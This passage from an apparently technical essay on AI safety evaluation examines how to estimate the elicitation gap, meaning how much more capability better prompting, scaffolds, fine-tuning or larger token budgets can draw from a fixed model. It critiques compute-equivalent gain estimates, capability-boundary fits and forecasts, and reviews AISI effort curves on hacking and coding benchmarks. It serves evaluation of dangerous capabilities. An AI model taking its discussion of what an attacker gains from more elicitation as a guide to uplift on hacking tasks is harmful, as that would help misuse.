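They call this rule very naive and applied it loosely. For few-shot prompting, they kept a CEG of 26 from one collection of language tests, although the other tests gave values above 200 twice and between 1 and 2 six times. The rule also uses an arithmetic mean, although a geometric mean suits multiples better. If an enhancement has a CEG of 20 on two kinds of test and 1 on the other three, the geometric mean is $20^{2/5}$, or about 3.3, which is less than half of their figure.

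The next step was to combine the enhancements within each category. Composability is the extent to which the gains of two enhancements multiply when someone applies both. Lifland and colleagues expressed it as an exponent $c$ on the smaller gain:

$$\text{CEG}_{\text{both}} = \text{CEG}_{\text{larger}} \times \text{CEG}_{\text{smaller}}^{\,c}.$$

The gains multiply in full when the exponent $c$ is 1, and the smaller gain adds nothing when $c$ is 0. The estimate for the tools category starts with WebGPT's gain of 8. RETRO, which looks up text similar to what the model is predicting, had a gain of 2 and was assigned an exponent of 0.2 because it resembles WebGPT. That made the total $8 \times 2^{0.2}$, or about 9. Toolformer, with a gain of 7 and an exponent of 0.3, raised the total to 16. If both exponents had been 1, the total would have been 112. Neither exponent is based on an experiment.

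The total for the fine-tuning data category also appears to contain an error. It starts at 30 with InstructGPT. The next entry, in which a model writes its own coding exercises to learn from, has a CEG of 5 and a composability of 0, so the total should stay at 30. In the table it jumps to 134 without explanation, then rises to 169 with a later entry. It would have ended at 38 with the stated exponents.

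### One total from five

To combine the categories, Lifland and colleagues sorted their totals from highest to lowest, $C_0$ to $C_4$, and chose a single composability constant $M$. (This $M$ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the set of methods $M$ in the formula for the elicitation gap.) The overall CEG is

$$C_0^{M^0} \times C_1^{M^1} \times C_2^{M^2} \times C_3^{M^3} \times C_4^{M^4}.$$

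The largest category counts in full and each smaller one counts for less, so the total is never below the best single category. However, the exponents depend only on rank, so the formula doesn't account for which enhancements work together.

The last running totals are 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. With $M = 0.6$, their preferred value, the formula gives

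$$169 \times 161^{0.6} \times 45^{0.36} \times 44^{0.216} \times 16^{0.13} \approx 45{,}000.$$

This calculation is not from Lifland and colleagues, who published a graph and its slope, but it uses only their formula and numbers. The table below repeats it for the other values of $M$ they consider defensible, next to the yearly trends they reported.

| $M$ | Total CEG by October 2023 | Reported trend, orders of magnitude a year | Equivalent yearly multiple |
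|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 45,000 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 1.6 | 40 |

Raising $M$ from 0.3 to 0.8 multiplies the total by about 2,000 without any change in the data. Projecting the trend forward three years widens the disagreement, because new enhancements would contribute a further factor of 63 at the lowest slope and 63,000 at the highest.

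Other choices also affect the results, though less than $M$ does. Correcting the fine-tuning data category to 38 reduces the total at $M = 0.6$ from 45,000 to about 19,000. The starting date affects the slope, because 18 of the 19 entries date from October 2021 or later. A line from the first entry, in May 2020, to the last, in October 2023, rises by about 0.95 orders of magnitude a year, while a line that starts in October 2021 rises by about 1.2.

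The total may also describe a system that nobody could afford to run. Lifland and colleagues limited their definition of an enhancement to techniques that multiply inference cost by no more than 100, a limit they call very arbitrary. Yet by their own figures, verification multiplies it by about 200 and LATS by about 160. If someone used both and the costs multiplied, each answer would cost about 32,000 times as much as a plain one. They acknowledge that rising compute use biases their trend upwards, but they expect this to roughly cancel out the downward bias from the many enhancements they think they missed. They offer no evidence that the two biases are similar in size.

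Diminishing returns are also a problem for any projection. For example, Lifland and colleagues say it would be practically impossible to find enhancements that make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which caps the total CEG for that model and task below 10,000. Their formula at $M = 0.6$ already exceeds this for the average task. Other models and tasks may have higher caps, but a straight-line projection on a logarithmic scale rises without limit.

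METR's experiment with GPT-4, from the same month, allows a rough check. METR combined enhancements from all five categories on one base model, for a total gain of 33 points. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which probably took about ten times as much training compute, added roughly 25 points. If points rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the combined enhancements were equivalent to $10^{33/25}$, or about 20 times the compute.

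This figure could easily be several times too low, because METR tested only a few techniques, its baseline already included basic tools and a demonstration in the prompt, and a line fitted to scores near zero is unreliable. But 45,000 is more than 2,000 times as large, and these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### The HotpotQA example

Lifland and colleagues based their choice of $M$ partly on one measured combination, ReAct with LATS on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. ReAct is a prompting method in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches. They used the same straight line to convert ReAct's 9-point gain into a CEG of 4 and LATS's 39-point gain into a CEG of about 400. The two together gained 49 points, for a CEG of about 1,850. Multiplying the separate CEGs gives only 1,600, so they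 took the pair's composability to be close to 1. They had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant, and they counted the result as a reason to choose a higher $M$.

However, the scores come from two different papers. In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 500 questions and got 22.4 per cent with a plain prompt and 31.4 per cent with ReAct. The LATS scores come from *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models*, in which Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) used 100 questions. Lifland and colleagues seem to have subtracted the plain score in *FireAct* from the LATS scores of 61 and 71 per cent, which gives their 39 and 49 points. But Zhou and colleagues' own plain score was 32 per cent. Against that baseline, LATS has a CEG of about 86 and the combination about 400. ReAct alone also scored 32 per cent in their tests, so its CEG is 1.

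More importantly, LATS already used ReAct prompts in the version that Lifland and colleagues call LATS "by itself". In the version that scored 71 per cent, the model first tried chain of thought and switched to ReAct if that failed. The extra 10 points therefore came from adding chain of thought, which raised the plain score by only 2 points when used alone. The switch also relied on feedback from the test environment about whether each answer was right. With 100 questions, the standard error on each score is about 5 points, which is enough to double or halve a CEG.

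Zhou and colleagues' paper contains a better test of composability. If performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, multiplying CEGs is the same as adding points. The exponent then follows directly from the scores, without any estimate of how many points a tenfold increase in compute is worth:

$$c = \frac{\Delta_{\text{both}} - \Delta_{\text{larger}}}{\Delta_{\text{smaller}}},$$

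where each $\Delta$ is a gain in points over the same baseline. Self-reflection, in which a model writes a critique of its failed attempt before trying again, added 19 points to ReAct. LATS without self-reflection added 26 points, and full LATS added 31. (This comparison puts full LATS at 63 per cent, not 61.) So self-reflection added only 5 of its 19 points on top of the search, and $c$ is $5/19$, or about 0.26. Zhou and colleagues suggest that search and self-reflection help with some of the same questions.

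The same paper can thus support a composability of about 1 or about 0.26, depending on the pair of techniques and how one interprets the scores. Setting $M$ to 0.26 in the formula gives a total CEG of about 900, while setting it to 1 gives about 860 million.

### Experiments with real combinations

Lifland and colleagues cautioned readers not to take the trend of one order of magnitude a year too seriously. They concluded that the CEG has serious flaws, for much the same reasons as in the previous section, and tentatively recommended that future work focus on trends in raw performance. They preferred to study a particular danger with benchmarks close to it rather than rely on an average task. They mainly asked for experiments that keep the model fixed and test many combinations of enhancements, which they were surprised not to find in the literature.

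Several experiments have tested post-training enhancements separately and together on a fixed model, but they report raw scores. No published experiment seems to have reported such results as compute-equivalent gains.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added components to a simple scaffold and tested them on ProgramBench, where a model has to write a whole program from scratch. With Qwen3.7-Max, file-handling tools raised the score by 4.57 points, and helper agents specialised for the task raised it by 5.91. All the components together raised it by 7.37, well below the sum of those two gains. This shortfall doesn't establish that the gains overlap, because the full set also included a component that compresses the record of earlier steps, which lowered the score by 4.86 points when used alone. Subtracting that loss from the sum of the two gains leaves 5.62, which is less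 than the combined result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the same pattern. The experiment doesn't show whether the useful components overlap or offset the damage from the harmful ones.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. The researchers had an AI agent rewrite the scaffold around GPT-5.4 over ten rounds. They then added each of the four new parts separately to the original scaffold and tested each version on 89 tasks done in a computer terminal.

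| Scaffold | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | |
| With new memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| With new tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| With new middleware only (code that checks and controls the model's steps) | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| With new system prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| With all four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

Lin and colleagues compare the 7.3-point gain from all the parts combined with the 11.1 points that the three helpful parts add up to. Including the prompt's loss lowers that sum to 8.8, which exceeds the combined gain by 1.5 points, little more than one task. The evidence of overlap is stronger on the 30 hardest tasks, where the model scored 63.3 per cent with memory alone and 53.3 per cent with the full set. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts prompt the model to check its work at the end, so together they waste its steps on repeated checks. An attacker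 could try both versions and keep the better one, so the elicitation gap depends on the best combination available, which may leave out some enhancements that work well alone.

The gain from combining two methods can also be far larger than the sum of their separate gains. *Humains-Junior* (2025) reports tests of a small model with and without a scaffold, and with and without fine-tuning, using 500 questions in each of the four conditions. The model scored 55.0 per cent with neither, 58.5 per cent with the scaffold alone, 55.0 per cent with fine-tuning alone, and 72.7 per cent with both. Perhaps the fine-tuning taught the model to use the scaffold, a skill that would not help without one.

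The SaferAI formula cannot reproduce this result. An enhancement with no effect of its own has a CEG of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. Testers who tried the scaffold and the fine-tuning separately would have found a gain of at most 3.5 points and missed the 17.7-point gain from combining them. This result comes from one small model and one test, but such errors are especially dangerous because they make the elicitation gap look smaller than it is.

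*Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (2024) tested nine pairings of a task with a model, and using both techniques beat the better one alone in seven. That result supports combining enhancements, but it doesn't yield an exponent without the size of each separate gain.

The only experiments that measure combinations in CEGs concern changes to how a model is trained from scratch. Gundlach and colleagues found that the changes separating a modern Transformer from an LSTM had a combined CEG of 7.9, while multiplying the separate estimates gave 21.7. For four later refinements to the Transformer, the combined CEG was 1.33 and the product was 3.55. They compare the separate tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would exaggerate the value of the modern engine because the car's other parts don't fit the old one. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain, since their individual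 training curves give a combined CEG of 2.7 for the refinements instead of 1.33. Both figures are below the product, which is a reason to doubt that the CEGs of enhancements can simply be multiplied.

Larger designs are beginning to appear. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) covers 167 configurations of systems that look up documents for a model, and reports a strong interaction between two components, meaning that the effect of each depends on the setting of the other. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes testing five scaffold extensions on a common base. The researchers intend to run 16 of the 32 possible on/off combinations, which is enough to estimate each extension's average effect and every interaction between two extensions, if interactions among three or more are negligible. SaferAI's estimate also has five categories, so the same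 design could replace its single guessed constant with ten measured interactions, at least for one model and one benchmark.

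## Estimating attainable performance from many developers' results

We can estimate attainable performance from what developers have already achieved, instead of adding up the gains from individual techniques. Thousands of developers have published fine-tuned models, often starting from base models with similar training compute. Their best scores show how much performance people have got out of that compute with whatever mix of techniques they used, so we don't have to guess a composability exponent.

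In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and two co-authors built scaling laws from about 100 public models. Their approach assumes that a few underlying abilities explain most benchmark scores, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. They used it to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests. They also predicted how much chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting would help as models improved. Those predictions cover particular known methods, not the best result any available method could produce.

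### The upper edge

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the upper edge of the distribution, which they call a capability boundary. They used existing scores for about 5,000 models, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. They then tested more than 2,000 others with the same procedure. The six benchmarks in the main analysis cover following instructions (IFEval), competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), science questions (GPQA), broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and two kinds of reasoning (BBH and MuSR). They plotted each score against the base model's pre-training compute, so all fine-tuned versions of a base model share the same horizontal position.

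The boundary is the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed. Zhang and colleagues did not use the top score because it tends to rise as more people submit models, even if nobody's methods improve, and because it can be an outlier. One model based on Llama 3.2 1B scored 48 per cent on MATH Level 5, while the next best model with the same base scored 8 per cent. The first model has "Benchmaxx" in its name, which suggests that its developer was aiming for high benchmark scores.

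Quantile regression finds the boundary by penalising errors unequally. If $r$ is a model's score minus the boundary, the penalty, known as the pinball loss, is

$$\rho_\tau(r) = \begin{cases} \tau r & \text{if } r \ge 0 \\ (1-\tau)\,|r| & \text{if } r < 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose five models with the same compute score 10, 30, 40, 50 and 80, and we want the 0.75 quantile. With the boundary at 50, three models fall below it by 40, 20 and 10 points, which adds a penalty of $0.25 \times 70 = 17.5$. One model exceeds it by 30 points, which adds $0.75 \times 30 = 22.5$. The total penalty is 40, the lowest for any boundary. A boundary at 40 or at 80 would give 47.5. If the best model had scored 95 instead of 80, the boundary with the lowest penalty would still be 50, although the mean score would have risen from 42 to 45.

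At $\tau = 0.98$, a model above the boundary costs 49 times as much as one equally far below it. Zhang and colleagues minimised a slightly smoothed version of this penalty over all the models at once, with an S-shaped curve as the boundary:

$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta z)}},$$

where $z$ is the logarithm of pre-training compute, $y_0$ is the floor, $L$ is the height of the rise, and $a$ and $\beta$ set its position and steepness.

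At $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, the fitted boundary is 83 per cent on IFEval, 54 per cent on MATH Level 5 and 42 per cent on GPQA. If testers measured 40 per cent on MATH Level 5 for a model with that much compute, the estimated gap would be 14 percentage points.

### Checking the boundary against later models

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others lasting three months each. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and checked it against the next period's models. If the boundary still held, about 2 per cent of those models should have exceeded it. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that target.

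This test is less strict than it sounds. If 4 per cent of new models exceed the boundary, twice as many as predicted, the error is 2 points. A useless boundary set at 100 per cent for every model would also be 2 points off, because no model can exceed it. The pinball loss is better evidence because it penalises a boundary that is far too high. The S-shaped curve's loss on later models, averaged over all six benchmarks, was 21 per cent lower than that of a boundary that ignored compute. Compute therefore helps predict attainable performance, but the improvement is moderate.

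Too many new models exceeded the old boundary on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, especially in the earliest comparison. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model, using parameter count and release date, to see how far the boundaries had moved. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Level 5 and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data.

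The rise on MMLU-Pro is surprisingly large for a benchmark on which the boundary was supposed to be stable. Part of the explanation is probably that developers now train models of a given size on much more text, and therefore with more compute. Slow drift could also contribute, since a boundary can pass every three-month check and still move a long way over two years. Neither rise measures the effect of better elicitation on a fixed model.

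A longer check used models published up to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. Some were new fine-tuned versions of old base models, so this check is the most relevant evidence for elicitation. The best new scores mostly stayed below the old boundaries, and the main exceptions were on MATH Level 5. The boundaries were less stable on an earlier version of the leaderboard. Those for GSM8K and TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods) jumped between the first two periods, and every benchmark had saturated by the third.

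Keeping a boundary up to date doesn't require testing every model. Zhang and colleagues chose which models to test and recovered nearly the same curves with about 20 per cent of the full testing budget.

### From a boundary to a gap

A boundary describes a population of models, so it can misstate the elicitation gap of any one model. Two base models with equal compute may have learned from data of very different quality, and the worse one may not reach the boundary with any amount of fine-tuning. For that model, the example's 14-point estimate of the gap would be too large. For an unusually good base model, it would be too small.

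The boundary also covers only part of elicitation. Zhang and colleagues tested all the models in the same way, so the differences between scores reflect how developers trained the models and don't measure what an attacker would gain from a better scaffold or a larger token budget. We also don't know what the developers near the boundary spent, so the estimate has no definite budget $b$.

The 0.98 quantile also doesn't match the definition of the elicitation gap, which uses the best available method. Zhang and colleagues describe their estimates as conservative, which is true for a developer who wants to know what a training budget will reliably achieve. For someone assessing danger, underestimating is the riskier mistake. Zhang and colleagues argue that several developers usually copy a real improvement, so an isolated high score is more likely to come from leaked answers or tuning to the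 test. That is a sensible rule for published techniques, but an attacker has no reason to publish a method, so other developers may never copy it.

### Forecasts with dates

Companies rarely disclose the training compute of their leading models, so a boundary based on compute is hard to apply to them. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used release dates instead. They fitted a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark scores from Elo ratings. When they tested this method on past results for 38 models, the typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for predictions made directly from compute.

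They made two forecasts to account for elicitation. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their own simple scaffold, which gave each model a command line, Python and a file editor, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best scores on public leaderboards. Scores could differ greatly between scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent with the simple scaffold and 62.2 per cent with the best public one.

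The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the best scores by the end of 2025, as given in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It includes the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems, scored so that 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Survey median | Best score |
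|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench, and the survey made similar errors on both. On RE-Bench, the survey was almost exactly right and the fitted curve was far too low, though the best score covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a score of 1 around December 2026, about a year too late. Their 95 per cent interval included the end of 2025, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to help with most decisions.

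The low-elicitation forecast can be compared with Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which tested models with a simple scaffold that offered only a command line. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in November 2025, solved 76.4 per cent of the problems, 22 points above the forecast. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.2 used an average of 2.09 million tokens per problem in this test, more than Pimpale and colleagues allowed for any attempt. They had warned that their forecasts did not account for reasoning models and might be too cautious.

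The forecast was even further off on the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds. Pimpale and colleagues' figures implied a gap of 33 points in January 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own set-up, only 4.5 points above the model's result in Vals AI's simple scaffold. A more elaborate scaffold might have widened that gap, but Opus 4.5 clearly needed much less help on this benchmark than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. By September 2026, ten models had passed 90 per cent in Vals AI's scaffold, a level the low-elicitation forecast had predicted for January 2028.

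SWE-bench Verified is a poor measure at these levels. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If a model could not solve any of those fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent, below the high-elicitation forecast. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Epoch AI puts the share of flawed problems at 5 to 10 per cent and doubts that they held scores down to 80 per cent. Whichever estimate is right, the 6-point error on this benchmark is weak evidence about the forecasting method, and the errors on Cybench and RE-Bench are more informative.

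Three benchmarks on one date make a short track record, but CEGs have no comparable record, because the plain model in the comparison usually doesn't exist and later results can rarely prove a CEG wrong. Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores that anyone could check a year later, and Zhang and colleagues' boundary is just as easy to check. If developers publish 200 new models with a given amount of compute, about four should exceed the boundary. If 20 do, it was too low.

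### Gaps in the published results

A forecast based on other developers' results depends on how hard those developers tried. Developers compete to top software and mathematics benchmarks, but they have much less reason to publish their best results on dangerous tasks. None of the six benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' main analysis tests hacking or weapons knowledge. The boundary also moved much further for mathematics than for general knowledge, so a boundary from an ordinary benchmark may not predict performance on a dangerous skill well.

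Of the benchmarks Pimpale and colleagues forecast, Cybench comes closest to measuring a dangerous skill. Their two forecasts for it differed by only 11 points, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified. They suggested that people had put far less effort into elicitation on Cybench. A small difference between simple and elaborate scaffolds could therefore mean that few people had tried, rather than that there was little to gain. Progress on Cybench was rapid in 2025, and Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt per task than Claude Opus 4.1 did with ten.

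Even ordinary benchmarks have few comparable results for large models. In the last leaderboard period, Zhang and colleagues had 197 models based on Llama 3 8B but only ten based on Llama 2 70B, the largest base model with at least ten entries. We would expect only 0.2 of those ten models to score above the 0.98 quantile, so their scores barely constrain the boundary, and smaller models' results largely determine the curve at the high-compute end. Zhang and colleagues also checked their boundaries only within the range of compute that consecutive periods shared, which would exclude a model trained with more compute than any before it.

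For leading closed models, even the training compute is often unknown. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that probably no company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, but that secrecy about compute makes this hard to confirm. Compute may also matter less for these models. When Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to public results for leading models, scores rose with compute on GPQA Diamond but showed no such pattern on MATH Level 5. Forecasting from release dates avoids the problem of secret compute, but it predicts the same score for every leading model released in the same month, including one with an unusually large elicitation gap.

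Published results also cover only methods that somebody has already used. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the boundary, and that this would show up as too many models above it in the next period. By then, the developer would already have had to decide whether to release the model.

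## Measuring performance against elicitation effort

Other developers' results rarely show how much effort went into a score. Testers can measure the effect of effort with an effort curve, by giving one model increasing resources and recording how its performance changes. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced the most systematic set of curves, plotting success against tokens for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks.

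### Reading a curve off finished runs

Testers can measure performance at different token budgets with a single experiment. They give the model one large budget and record how many tokens it had used when it first reached its final score. A run that solves its task after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at every smaller budget and as a success at 3 million or more.

Let $s_i$ be the final score of run $i$, which is usually 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one, and let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. With $N$ runs, the height of the curve at $t$ tokens is

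$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. For tasks with a right answer, $S(t)$ is simply the share of runs that solved their task within $t$ tokens.

Suppose a model makes ten runs with a cap of 10 million tokens, and four of them succeed, after 0.5, 2, 4 and 8 million tokens. The curve stands at 10 per cent at 1 million tokens, 30 per cent at 5 million and 40 per cent at the cap. To describe how fast it is still rising there, McFadyen and colleagues use the gain from the last doubling of the budget:

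$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{S(\text{cap}) - S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

In the example, the last doubling added 10 points, so the slope at the cap is $10/0.301$, or about 33 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off if this slope is below 1 point, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. That threshold is very fine for the number of runs they had. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, each success adds 0.2 points, so two successes in the last doubling are enough to make a curve count as still rising. On their 12 FrontierMath problems, a single such success in 60 runs gives a slope of 5.5.

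The scoring method also prevents the curve from ever falling, because each run is scored by its best answer so far, even if the model later replaces that answer with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, the solve rate dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations scored against doctors' criteria, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

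Estimating performance at small budgets from a large-budget run also assumes that the model would have worked the same way with a smaller budget. METR could plot its 2024 results this way because it had not told its agents what their budgets were. A model that knows it has only 1 million tokens might hurry and finish a task that would otherwise have taken it 3 million. The curve would then be too low at small budgets, which would exaggerate the benefit of larger ones.

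### The AISI experiment

The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: three successive versions each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5. McFadyen and colleagues tested them on five benchmarks, using the same ReAct-style scaffold, and ran each model ten times on each task. In five runs, the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved. Results for the other two benchmarks, which test hacking, came from earlier AISI work that used some different models, always gave feedback, and made five runs per task.

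A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. To let it use millions of tokens in a run, the scaffold replaced the older part of the record with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, a technique called context compaction. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a second model ended the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that testers usually allow and the cap. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the upper end. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, a figure that is not in the paper.

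| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Cap, tokens | Gain, points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

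TerminalBench, which consists of tasks done in a computer terminal, seems to have almost no improvement left according to the gain column, but it is close to FrontierMath in the last column. Its gain is small mainly because the comparison covers only 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the token cap, which supports this explanation.

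All ten models that AISI tested on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at the cap of 100 million tokens. The oldest of the five had levelled off at a low level of performance, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, at a high one.

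Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving at the cap. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, and on HealthBench every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

A curve can be flat because runs ended early, rather than because the model kept working without success. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended before using its 10 million tokens because the model began to repeat itself. The same happened in more than nine out of ten runs on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, compared with about two thirds on TerminalBench. The horizontal axis shows each run's token budget, which can be far more than the run used. HealthBench's flat curve is therefore good evidence that these models ran out of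 new answers in this scaffold, but it provides very little evidence about what 10 million tokens of useful work would achieve.

### A 25 per cent gain on the same software tests

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 summary of the institute's work on token budgets, seems to contradict the table. It reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software engineering performance by about 25 per cent, and it names TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, for which the table shows gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points.

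The figures cover different parts of the curve. On SWE-Bench Pro, the range from 1 to 10 million tokens is within what testers already use, so none of the improvement there is a gain beyond the usual budget. On TerminalBench, only the improvement after 7.3 million tokens is beyond that budget. AISI doesn't specify whether it means 25 percentage points or a relative increase of 25 per cent, but either is possible if most of the rise comes early.

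The choice of starting point matters. TerminalBench sets time limits instead of token budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into tokens using their own runs. The 1.3-point gain starts from 7.3 million tokens, which corresponds to the longest limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so at least half the tasks normally get far fewer tokens than that. The larger figure is therefore more relevant to a tester who wants to know how much an ordinary TerminalBench score leaves out.

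### What feedback adds

Suppose the answer to a question is a whole number from 1 to 20, and a model can only guess. With one attempt, it will be right 5 per cent of the time. If it can keep answering and is told each time that it was wrong, it will be right within 20 attempts without having learned anything about the subject. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason, but other questions can also have only a few plausible answers.

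The gain from further answers is the difference between success at the first answer and success at any answer in the run. On Humanity's Last Exam, this gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it was 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made a statistically significant difference to whether a run ever succeeded only on these two benchmarks, though the gains were also somewhat larger with feedback on the other three.

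Feedback also changes how much extra tokens appear to help. The 11.9-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam in the table is an average of 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Someone who can't check the answers would therefore get only about half the improvement seen in the feedback runs.

Even 8.3 is too favourable a figure for such a user. A run without feedback gets full credit if any of its answers is right, even though neither the model nor the user can identify which one that is. On Humanity's Last Exam, models needed 12 answers to achieve 90 per cent of the available improvement, and a user who receives 12 different answers still has to pick one. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a language model choose the answer, which recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks.

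Estimates of the elicitation gap therefore need separate curves for actors who can check results and those who can't. Someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory is in the second group, because a mistake there may take weeks to show up.

### One long run or ten short ones

An actor with 10 million tokens can use them all in one long run or split them across ten runs of 1 million. McFadyen and colleagues call these serial and parallel scaling. To compare the two, they kept the total token budget at each benchmark's cap and counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

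| Benchmark | Total budget, tokens | Solved with one run | Solved with ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (score above the median) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs solved 19 percentage points more of the questions than one long run using the same total number of tokens. Most models' serial curves had levelled off on this benchmark, so a tester looking only at those curves would have concluded that more tokens were nearly useless. The elicitation gap formula uses the best result an actor can get within a budget, and finding that result requires trying different ways of dividing the budget.

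Splitting a token budget across several short runs helps only if each run is long enough to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs overtook a single run at a total of about 219,000 tokens. The crossover came between 5 and 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, and between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

Repeated attempts help only if failures are partly due to chance. Two models might each succeed in 10 per cent of runs. If the first has a 10 per cent chance on every task, it will solve a given task at least once in ten independent runs about 65 per cent of the time. If the second always solves the same tenth of the tasks and no others, it will still have solved only 10 per cent of them after ten runs. A curve of average success per run can't distinguish the two models, although the first is far more useful to a patient attacker.

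McFadyen and colleagues separate these cases by measuring reach, which is whether a model solved a task in at least two runs, and reliability, which is how often it solved the tasks within its reach. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and greater reliability on five. Repeated runs add less when a model is more reliable, and the benefit of dividing the budget among several runs shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks in the table. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

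### Hacking tests with tens of millions of tokens

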